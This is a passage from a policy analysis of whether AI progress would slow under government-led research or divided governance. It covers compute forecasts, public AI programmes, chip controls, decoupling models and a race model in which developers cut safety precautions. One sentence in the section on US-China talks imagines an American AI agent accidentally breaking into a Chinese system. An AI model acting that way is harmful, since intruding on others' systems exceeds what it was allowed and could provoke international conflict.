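Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecast, reported in the press in September 2025, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will complete one-month software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

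The model predicts that if algorithms stay the same, the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In a test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI language models in which only the compute varies, the line was almost straight but levelled off slightly at the top. If that bend is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

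The model's main weakness is that it treats past progress as one steady trend. Epoch found that METR's time horizons grew faster with reasoning models. If compute growth did not speed up by as much at the same time, a change of method altered the pace, and the proportional rule does not account for such changes. It could also miss a slowdown when a method stops producing gains.

Ho and colleagues found that the index closely tracks the logarithm of time horizon. Their equation, converted to index points, implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. So if the index rises steadily, the time horizon grows exponentially. The same progress can therefore fit both ends of the CEPS axis, exponential growth and steady growth without leaps, depending on the scale used to measure it.

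At 4.6 points a year, the time horizon would still double about once a year. Twenty doublings would multiply it by about a million, but that is far outside the range where anyone has tested the equation and shouldn't count as a prediction. Under logarithmic growth, the 17-point gain in the table would multiply the time horizon by about 14. AI clearly remains an assistant for the whole period only under logarithmic growth or a plateau.

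### The measured pace in 2025 and 2026

The published index shows no sign that AI stopped improving after 2025. When the CEPS report came out in November 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 153.1. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, and the 90% ranges of the two scores do not overlap. The plateau in the CEPS definition was out of date within seven months, at least in the fields that the index covers.

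Logarithmic growth doesn't fit the recent record either. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, whereas a logarithmic curve would have flattened. However, two years of data are weak evidence about the next nineteen years.

The evidence for acceleration is weaker than the evidence for continued growth. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress roughly doubled in the spring of 2024, but their method also detected acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none. Epoch's later comparison of eight growth curves is a stronger test because it measured how well each curve predicted scores not used to fit it. However, none of the eight was logarithmic, and only those made of separate straight segments could have shown a slower recent pace.

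Measurement also becomes unreliable near the frontier. Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. Long tasks are hard to measure because evaluators have to estimate how long a person would need. In April 2026 Epoch announced that Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, had rewritten a 16,000-line biology toolkit on its own, a job Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. That comes close to one of the triggers Sarma and colleagues proposed, but the task was unusually favourable because the original software shows exactly what the new version should do.

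### Could AI research make up for scarce inputs?

If AI systems did the work of AI researchers, new algorithms might arrive fast enough to compensate for slower growth in chips and money. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", more work on algorithms to partly compensate, and AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

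In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits progress in algorithms, so extra researchers, whether human or AI, add nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, treats the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. It nevertheless concludes that there is a good chance this need would not prevent rapid self-improvement. Forethought says it has limited confidence in the note.

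Much depends on this assumption. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to their model, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight in producing new algorithms and compute one-third. If compute growth halves while staff numbers keep growing as before, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. If AI made the effective research workforce grow by a factor of ten a year, the same figures imply that algorithms would eventually improve by a factor of about 4.3 a year, even with no growth in experimental compute. In the worked example, that would be enough for about 8 points a year without any extra chips for training.

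The appendix assumes that labour can replace compute without limit, which is doubtful. A thousand researchers sharing enough chips for ten will soon be waiting for experiments to finish. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, and they compete for them with paying customers. Better software eases that competition somewhat. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

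## Would AI advance more slowly if governments led the research?

The pace of AI research depends on money, chips and ideas, whoever leads it. Most of the CEPS experts expected governments to use these more cautiously than companies do. "Leading" research can mean four different activities, and whether the experts were right depends on which one is meant.

### Four kinds of leadership

A government can fund research, choose its goals, own the resulting models or regulate private laboratories, and it can do any of these without the others. A tax credit for AI research funds the work but lets companies choose the goals. A health service that promises to buy any program that detects kidney disease early has chosen a goal before spending anything. A defence ministry can own a model that a company trained for it, and a licensing authority can delay a model that it didn't pay for and doesn't own.

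The slower scenario requires governments to choose the goals and fund a large share of the work. Aires Gomes and colleagues explain the experts' vote by pointing to "who funds AI research and for what purpose". Public ownership is optional, since small companies build many of the products. Participants also named ethical oversight, regulation of sectors such as health, and democratic checks among the factors that slow development.

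The scenario also depends on a condition that the CEPS report never states, which is that frontier AI will slow down only if private research shrinks or governments restrain it. A public programme adds to the research that companies already do, unless it takes their money, chips or staff, or the law restricts them. A European health mission, for example, would not by itself slow OpenAI. If private research shrank because the "AI bubble" burst, the crash would be the cause of the slowdown, regardless of who chose the research goals afterwards.

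### Why governments might be slower

Most governments have too little money to lead frontier AI research alone. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that no single middle power (roughly, a country with less weight than the United States or China) could pay for a frontier AI project, because its capital markets are too shallow and its government could not afford to bear the cost instead. Leicht proposes a coalition, but concedes that some readers will take the plan as proof that it could never work.

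Richer states have money for research, but their legislatures have to approve the spending every year. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science led by the US Department of Energy, in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives its goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. A year after the launch, its next budget was still unsettled. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft allowed about $468 million for work related to Genesis. The department was still operating at the previous year's funding level, under a stopgap law that ran until 11 December. Darío Gil, the mission's director, said "we are limited by funding".

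The CEPS participants worried that public missions would need long funding cycles and stable institutions, "which political systems rarely maintain", and that voters who see governments as wasteful might turn against the spending.

Public procurement is also slow. In February 2025, the European Commission announced its plan for AI gigafactories, which are very large, partly publicly funded data centres. It opened the call for bids in July 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, decisions are due by early 2027, followed by contracts and then up to 18 months before a site starts operating. The first gigafactories could therefore open more than three years after the announcement. xAI built its Colossus data centre in four months, not counting planning.

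Governments also want things other than capability. A team training a model to recognise childhood cancers, for example, is not working on better general-purpose models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* argues that funding AI sector by sector has left Europe vulnerable, because general-purpose models already beat specialised ones at finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing disease. If this is right, a mission that commissions a separate tool for each problem gets less capability for its money. A mission could instead adapt a private company's general-purpose model, in which case its choice of goal would have little effect on how fast the most capable models improve.

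Some of the delay comes from how public bodies work, and governments can change that. The same response cites the first evaluation of SPRIN-D, Germany's agency for high-risk innovation, which credited the agency with a much faster working culture than traditional research funders. The Centre for Future Generations made this argument while lobbying for a similar new European institution. The CEPS participants disagreed about whether government leadership would mean more red tape or less.

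### Why governments might be faster

A minority of the CEPS experts thought that states could match the pace of companies by pooling resources. Unlike a company, a government can order rival laboratories to combine their chips, give one project priority for electricity, and keep raising its spending for years without waiting for returns.

Fear of a rival could motivate a government to advance AI quickly. *IV. The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that the American security establishment would become heavily involved in AI around 2026 or 2027, much as it did with the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the leading American laboratories are open to espionage and sabotage, and that the stakes are too high to leave them that way. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review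 Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

Security measures could also slow a project down. Researchers who need clearances and can't publish or discuss their results lose some of the exchange of ideas that helps a field advance. A government's motive for racing therefore also leads it to take precautions that could slow its research.

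### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what an American project could achieve with the government's full support. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private chips and invest a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. The Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of GDP and Apollo at about 0.8%, equivalent to $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy.

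They first worked out what the larger sum would buy if the government spent it in each of three years. The main inputs were as follows:

- 80% of the money goes on hardware.
- A dollar of hardware performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and this improves by 30% a year.
- The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
- The chips do useful work 40% of the time.
- Less precise arithmetic doubles their speed.

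Multiplying these together gives:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

For a second estimate, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales of AI chips in the United States and assumed that one project controlled nearly all of those chips. The project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their main estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

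Such a run would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought that the government could secure that much power. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and an American law, the Defense Production Act, lets the government have its own orders filled first.

Pooling compute alone would have a smaller effect. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which is about a year's worth of growth. By the formula in the previous section, that much compute adds about 8 points to the capabilities index. This equals only seven months of progress at the recent pace, because better algorithms account for the rest of each year's gain. Pooling a country's chips would also be a one-time gain.

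The estimate deals mainly with physical limits. Berg and Ho assume ample investment and political support, which the sceptics doubt a government would provide. They add that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that a huge buyer would push up prices, and that developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one. The estimate is therefore close to an upper limit on what a determined state could do, and is of little use for predicting what an ordinary research ministry would do.

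### The money in late 2026

Private spending has since passed the Apollo benchmark. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' combined capital spending plans after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, raised theirs again in July. The $725 billion includes spending outside AI and outside the United States, but it is about three times the yearly sum in Berg and Ho's larger case and equivalent to roughly 2.4% of American GDP. An Apollo-sized government budget would no longer exceed private spending, so the state's remaining advantage would be its power to pool resources.

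Public programmes are far smaller. The table lists promises and results separately. The figures for RAISE, a European institute for AI in science, and for China and India come from the authorities' public announcements.

| Programme | Money promised | Period | Goal | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | Over $5 billion from federal agencies, plus $2.5 billion from companies, partly in services | From November 2025, with a ten-year goal | Double the productivity of American research | A shared computing platform and 297 projects under way or selected |
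| AI gigafactories (EU) | Up to €10 billion in public money; the Commission expects at least €20 billion more from investors | Construction from 2027 | Up to seven sites for training and running AI | No sites; bids due by 12 November 2026 |
| RAISE (EU) | €107 million for a pilot | Pilot from November 2025 | Pool computing power, data and researchers for AI in science | The pilot |
| AI Plus and state funds (China) | No single budget for AI Plus; 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in a national AI fund | AI Plus from 2025, with targets to 2035 | Over 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Wide use of AI, mostly with models from private firms |
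| IndiaAI Mission | About 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) | Five years from March 2024 | Public computing power, Indian models, data and skills | Over 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices, and a first group of Indian language models |

Most of these promises are not yet cash. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments that include datasets and research facilities as well as grants. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that the Defense Department expected to commit over $1.3 billion from its funds for fiscal year 2027, which had not yet begun. Google's $40 million contribution is in credits for its own services.

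Confirmed awards total much less. The Department of Energy awarded $320 million to develop the platform, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, and then over $250 million to the first 278 projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announces another $159 million for 12 larger projects. If these sums don't overlap, they total about $730 million, a thousandth of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Recipients will spend some of it over several years.

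Most of that money comes from the Energy Department's regular budget, as IFP notes, so little of it is new. AIP's *The Week of April 20, 2026* (2026) reports that the president's 2027 budget request would cut the department's Office of Science by 13%. In a hearing that AIP covered, Congressman Bill Foster called the mission a "Genesis tax" on other research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that AI tools serve every scientific field, so the money isn't lost to science. Both could be right, because a laboratory can lose funding and still benefit from the tools.

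Europe's gigafactories are further from completion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, points out that only about €1 billion of the total is committed. That matches the rules of the call, under which the EU can give four projects up to €100 million each in the first phase and three larger ones up to €200 million each. The second phase would bring the EU's share to €5 billion. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that member states would match that, giving the advertised €10 billion. The chips would come from American companies.

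India's government budgeted about 5.5 billion rupees for the mission's first financial year and later lowered the figure to 1.7 billion, about $20 million. Governments often underspend in the first year of a programme, but the cut shows that a headline budget figure is a poor guide to the pace of work.

The public pledges in the table total about $26 billion over several years, less than 4% of what the four companies plan to invest in one year. The true share is higher because China's state funding goes well beyond the one fund in the table, and includes a venture fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan over 20 years for several technologies. Even so, only a very large error would change the conclusion that public funding is much smaller than the companies' investment.

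The American government is also short of AI supercomputing capacity. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* describes Gil as vocal about this gap. The Genesis Mission fills part of it with computing power and access to models from companies. The government chooses the scientific problems, and private laboratories still develop the general models. By September 2026 this arrangement had not visibly slowed progress in frontier AI, since the capabilities index was still rising steadily.

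### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments have tried to lead AI research before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers. Engineers had defined the earlier generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to dense integrated circuits, but the fifth was meant to reason. Early plans described machines that could understand speech and translate between languages with 90% accuracy. The ministry founded a research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, and eight electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, lent it researchers.

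ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given the facts that Ann is Bea's mother and Bea is Carl's mother, and a rule defining a grandmother, the computer can conclude that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Harder problems need millions of such steps, so the institute designed computers that could perform many at once. The largest had 512 processors. One of the project's programs settled open questions in algebra, and many young engineers learned parallel computing at ICOT.

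Japan spent more than $400 million on its Fifth Generation computer project. Pollack (1992), in the New York Times article *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and produced little that Japanese computer companies wanted. The government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

ICOT's project fell short for several reasons. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that general-purpose workstations caught up with its special machines, and the workstations also ran the software customers already owned. Speech and translation depend on a great deal of knowledge that people can't easily write down as rules, and later systems succeeded by learning from examples instead. ICOT committed to logic programming at the start and kept to it for ten years. A government's tolerance of losses lets it support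 unfashionable research, but can also lead it to keep funding a mistaken method. A private investor might have stopped paying sooner.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

Japan's plans alarmed the US government. In 1983 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the Strategic Computing Initiative. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the extra spending over the next ten years at $1 billion.

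DARPA planned the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would allow faster computers, which would run AI software for vision, speech and reasoning. The top layer consisted of three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The applications gave Congress something concrete to vote for. They also tied the research to a timetable, which was hard to keep because each layer depended on results from the one below, and nobody could predict when breakthroughs would come.

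In May 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and later versions went faster. But changing light and shadows made its vision system unreliable, and it never came close to being useful on a battlefield. DARPA ended that part of the programme in the late 1980s. By then Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, had cut AI funding sharply because he doubted the field's methods. DARPA later shifted its emphasis to high-performance computing.

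The initiative never produced machine intelligence, but it paid for useful work on speech recognition and parallel computers. DARPA's support for research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University helped produce a van that a small neural network could steer in 1989. Neural networks, which learn from examples, became the basis of modern AI. Roland and Shiman conclude that the goal inspired related projects but did not solve the problem of coordinating them.

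These two projects only weakly support the CEPS experts' view. Both disappointed their sponsors, but neither made AI advance more slowly than it would have without public money. Private investors made similar bets in the 1980s on expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists, and on special computers to run them. That market collapsed at the end of the decade. Neither governments nor companies yet had the data, computing power or methods to succeed. The sums were also small. DARPA's $1 billion is worth roughly $3 billion in 2026 prices, less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

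A government that leads research can commit to the wrong technical method for a decade, as Japan did, or set practical goals and lose patience when progress is slower than promised, as DARPA did.

### China as a present test

China combines state direction with private laboratories on a scale that neither Japan nor the United States attempted in the 1980s. The State Council, China's cabinet, set the targets of the AI Plus plan in August 2025. Companies must register public chatbots and similar services with the authorities before offering them. The Chinese government leads more than the American government does in two of the four meanings, choosing goals and regulating.

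The Chinese government pays for less AI development than one might expect. DeepSeek, whose reasoning model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund. The following month, the internet company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund. The Centre for Future Generations points out that even DeepSeek's efficient methods depended on infrastructure worth billions of dollars.

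Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average after 2023, so progress has not plateaued under state direction. Europe's AI companies follow the market but have little compute. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate that European companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Both China and Europe lag by months, which suggests that access to chips and capital matters more than whether the state or the market sets the agenda. American export controls on chips make it hard to isolate the effect of China's own policies.

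China is also a limited test because its laboratories can learn from methods that others have already shown to work, so their speed depends partly on how fast the leaders move. If every large country had directed its research towards public missions, Chinese laboratories might have had no leader a few months ahead to copy. China's progress shows that a state can set goals for private companies without slowing them much, but not how fast AI would advance if every large country did the same.

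### Which kind of leadership would slow AI?

Government funding and goals would slow frontier AI only if they drew resources away from general AI research. Public pledges in 2026 are much too small to do that. A government could divert far more by reserving chips for its missions or by requiring companies to use part of their compute for them. The Genesis Mission, the gigafactory plan and IndiaAI include neither measure, and the CEPS participants didn't propose them.

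Public ownership could speed AI up or slow it down. A state that took over the leading laboratories to win a race would probably make AI advance faster at first by pooling compute. One that took them over out of caution could keep its best models small, secret or unused.

Regulation is the most direct way for governments to slow AI because it can stop work they don't fund. Barnett and Scher (2025), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe an extreme form in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Governments would build the means to monitor and restrict the use of specialised chips, then agree to halt frontier development until researchers could show that it was safe, possibly decades later. Barnett and Scher contrast this with an American national project that races for control of AI, in which the government also leads but development is very fast. Ordinary safety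 rules, such as testing before release, would delay developers far less than a halt.

The CEPS experts were therefore right about some forms of public leadership but generalized too far to others. A health or education mission doesn't slow AI merely because a ministry runs it. Such missions could determine how fast the whole field advances only if private investment first fell a long way. Even if the four companies cut their yearly spending by 90%, they would still invest about $70 billion a year, nearly three times the total of the public pledges in the table.

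## Would divided governance slow AI down?

The CEPS participants blamed the slowdown on divided governance as well as government-led research. The organisers had chosen to pair divided governance with slow growth. Countries can differ in their laws, technical standards, or access to chips, data and markets. Any of these divisions can exist without the others. For example, two countries with very different AI laws can buy the same chips.

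### Laws in late 2026

The EU has the most detailed AI law, but many of its strictest duties do not apply yet. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, will have to manage risks, document their data and make human oversight possible. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

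The US federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced an accord with leading AI companies that will include internal and external reviews of the technology, as Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord as a single page with no enforceable requirements. The companies are to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee that follows up on problems. By December, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they had agreed to set up the safety teams and hire the auditors before the end of the year, and wanted the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

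Governance can be divided within a bloc as well as between rival blocs. American states have passed binding AI laws, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but one of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster.

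China regulates particular AI services. Companies must register public chatbots and have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

These laws mostly govern what companies must check, disclose or label. None of them limits how capable a model may be or how much compute a developer may use to train it.

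### Talks between governments

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open an AI safety channel and hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor asking whether the agreement's text defines an "incident" and who answers at each end of the channel. The channel could matter if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese system, because Washington would have no easy way to show that it hadn't ordered an attack.

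Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI regulation at the summit, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

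In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, neither of which can bind a country or a company.

### Technical standards

Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish voluntary standards for AI through a joint committee. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing separate standards for the AI Act. A company that follows them can presume it meets the corresponding parts of the law. The European bodies could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it deals with risks to an organisation's aims, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. Their work ran late, which was one reason for the Omnibus.

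Companies set many of the standards that developers use every day, and developers in different countries still share them. DeepSeek's service accepts requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a customer can switch between the two by changing a few lines of code. AI agents will need more shared standards, because agents from different companies have to identify and trust one another. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the co-chair of a UN telecommunications initiative, who thinks Chinese, American and European firms can still agree on protocols.

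### Chips, data and markets

The United States and China are much more clearly divided over chips. Washington has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced a rule aimed at Chinese firms that use such chips abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the rule could strain the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

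American chip policy is inconsistent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider some sales to China case by case, and in November Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go there in two or three years, once better ones exist. Members of Congress want tighter controls. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump also said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not discussed this with his advisers. Such a ban would divide the United States from its allies as well as from China.

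Governments also restrict foreign AI services. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. Global Times reports that by late October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Private customers can still use DeepSeek's R1 model through Microsoft's cloud service.

### What division costs a developer

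If each bloc has its own rules, a company needs separate approval in each one, and approval costs about the same whatever the company's size. Suppose it costs €2 million in each of three blocs. A company with €10 million in yearly sales would spend €6 million, or 60% of its revenue, on approvals. Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than two hours. Divided rules therefore burden the small specialists that are expected to flourish in the slower scenario, with little effect on the companies that train frontier models.

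Even a large company may keep a product out of a market. In 2024, Apple held back its AI features on iPhones in the EU, blaming European competition law, and released them there about five months after their US release. This delayed access for European customers but did not slow the technology's development.

Losing revenue, ideas or chips would slow frontier research more. If a developer can sell in only one bloc, its investors have less reason to fund the next model. If laboratories stop publishing and researchers stop moving between countries, several teams will have to make the same discovery separately. A laboratory without chips can't train a large model.

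### Economic models of decoupling

Economists have estimated how a divided world would affect income, which is not a direct measure of AI capability. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022) models ten regions that learn from what they import. Standard trade models keep each country's technology fixed. In this one, a region's productivity in each industry depends partly on the productivity of the regions and industries that supply it. A car maker that buys advanced electronics, for example, can learn from their design. Góes and Bekkers chose the speed of learning that best matched economic growth between 2004 and 2019.

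They then divided the regions into a Western bloc around the United States and an Eastern bloc around China, based on votes in the UN General Assembly. In the severe case, the cost of trade between the blocs rises by about 160 percentage points, as if an exporter had to ship an extra 1.6 units for every unit that arrived, and trade between them falls by 98%. Welfare, roughly what people can afford to consume, falls by 1% to 8% in Western regions (median 4%) and by 8% to 12% in Eastern regions (median 10.5%). The Eastern regions lose more because they are poorer on average and have more to learn from the other bloc.

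A milder case raises tariffs between the blocs by 32 percentage points and reduces trade less. If the blocs separate only their trade in electronic equipment, losses are between 0.4% and 1.9%. This case is the closest to the chip controls of 2026, though it covers far more goods than AI chips.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar et al., 2023) gives a similar range, putting the long-run cost of fragmented trade at 0.2% to 7% of world output, and at 8% to 12% in some countries if technology also splits. The paper draws heavily on existing models, so it is not independent confirmation. *Growth Implications of a Fractured Trading System* (2025) also treats the loss of shared knowledge as greatly amplifying the damage from lost trade, and adds that the costs of the transition can exceed the final loss.

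We can learn little about AI directly from these figures. A loss of 10.5% would be a disaster for a region's people, but if the region's spending on AI compute fell by the same share, its AI models would score only about 0.6 points lower on the capabilities index, or two weeks of progress at the recent pace. The model behind these figures also has no neutral countries and puts India in China's bloc because of how India votes, although India buys most of its AI chips from American companies. And AI researchers learn from papers, open models and former colleagues as well as from imported goods, so either trade or the spread of AI ideas could stop while the other continued.

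The Federal Reserve working paper *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* examines another channel, the licensing of technology abroad. Political risk makes foreign partners more likely to break licensing contracts. Inventors then change what they charge, fewer foreign firms adopt the technology legally, and the reward for inventing changes. In the paper's model, fragmentation lowers the long-run growth rate, which is much more serious than a one-time loss.

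### Splitting the compute three ways

Suppose a single project could use all the world's AI compute, and governments then divided it equally among three blocs, each training its own model. Each bloc would have a third of the compute. In the formula for the capabilities index, its score would be:

C = a + b × log₁₀(E ÷ 3) = a + b × log₁₀(E) − b × log₁₀(3)

Each bloc is a factor of 3 behind the single project, or about 0.48 of a tenfold step (the base-10 logarithm of 3). At 12.8 points per tenfold step, that puts each bloc about 6 points behind, or five months at the recent pace.

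The last term in the formula does not change with time. If compute keeps growing as fast as before in every bloc, each bloc's score rises as steeply as the single project's would have and stays five months behind it. Duplication alone therefore can't turn steady growth into the logarithmic growth of the slower scenario.

The calculation assumes that the blocs still share their algorithms. If they kept these secret, each would also have only a third of the experiments to learn from. In the earlier example, algorithms improved threefold each year while compute grew fivefold, and Whitfill and colleagues treat the two rates as proportional. On that basis, each bloc's algorithms would eventually be about half as efficient as those of a single project. This would subtract another 4 points and bring the delay to about eight months. The delay would build up over some years, and progress would then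 return to its old pace.

An equal split is also unrealistic. The table shows what a bloc would lose with other shares of the compute if it still had access to everyone's algorithms.

| Bloc's share of AI compute | Points behind a single world project | Delay at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 | About 5 weeks |
| One third | 6.1 | About 5 months |
| 5% | 16.7 | About 13 months |

The most capable models would come from the largest bloc, so a more unequal split would slow them less. Even these small delays are probably overestimates, because they are measured against a single world project, which does not exist. Competing companies already divide the world's compute, and a border between two of them does not divide it further.

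Division would do lasting damage if it made budgets or ideas grow more slowly every year. Suppose smaller markets made investors more cautious, so that training compute grew fourfold each year instead of fivefold. The index would then rise by 13.8 points a year instead of 15, which is still steady growth and far from a plateau. After five years the loss would equal the loss from the three-way split, and after twenty it would be about 25 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

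### How rivalry could speed AI up

Divided governments may also compete, which can raise spending. If each of the three blocs tripled its compute out of fear of the others, the extra chips would cancel the loss from the split. Governments have already spent heavily to avoid depending on a rival. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, and in 2024 China created a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

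Rivalry can also make developers less careful. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams trying to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

For example, if the leader has a capability of 0.6 and its rival 0.5, and the rival takes no precautions, the leader can choose a precaution level of at most 0.1 without falling behind. The chance of avoiding disaster would then be at most 10%. In the full model, teams also fear a disaster, so they don't always cut precautions this far. The more they mind a rival winning, the more they cut. Adding teams can also make the race more dangerous.

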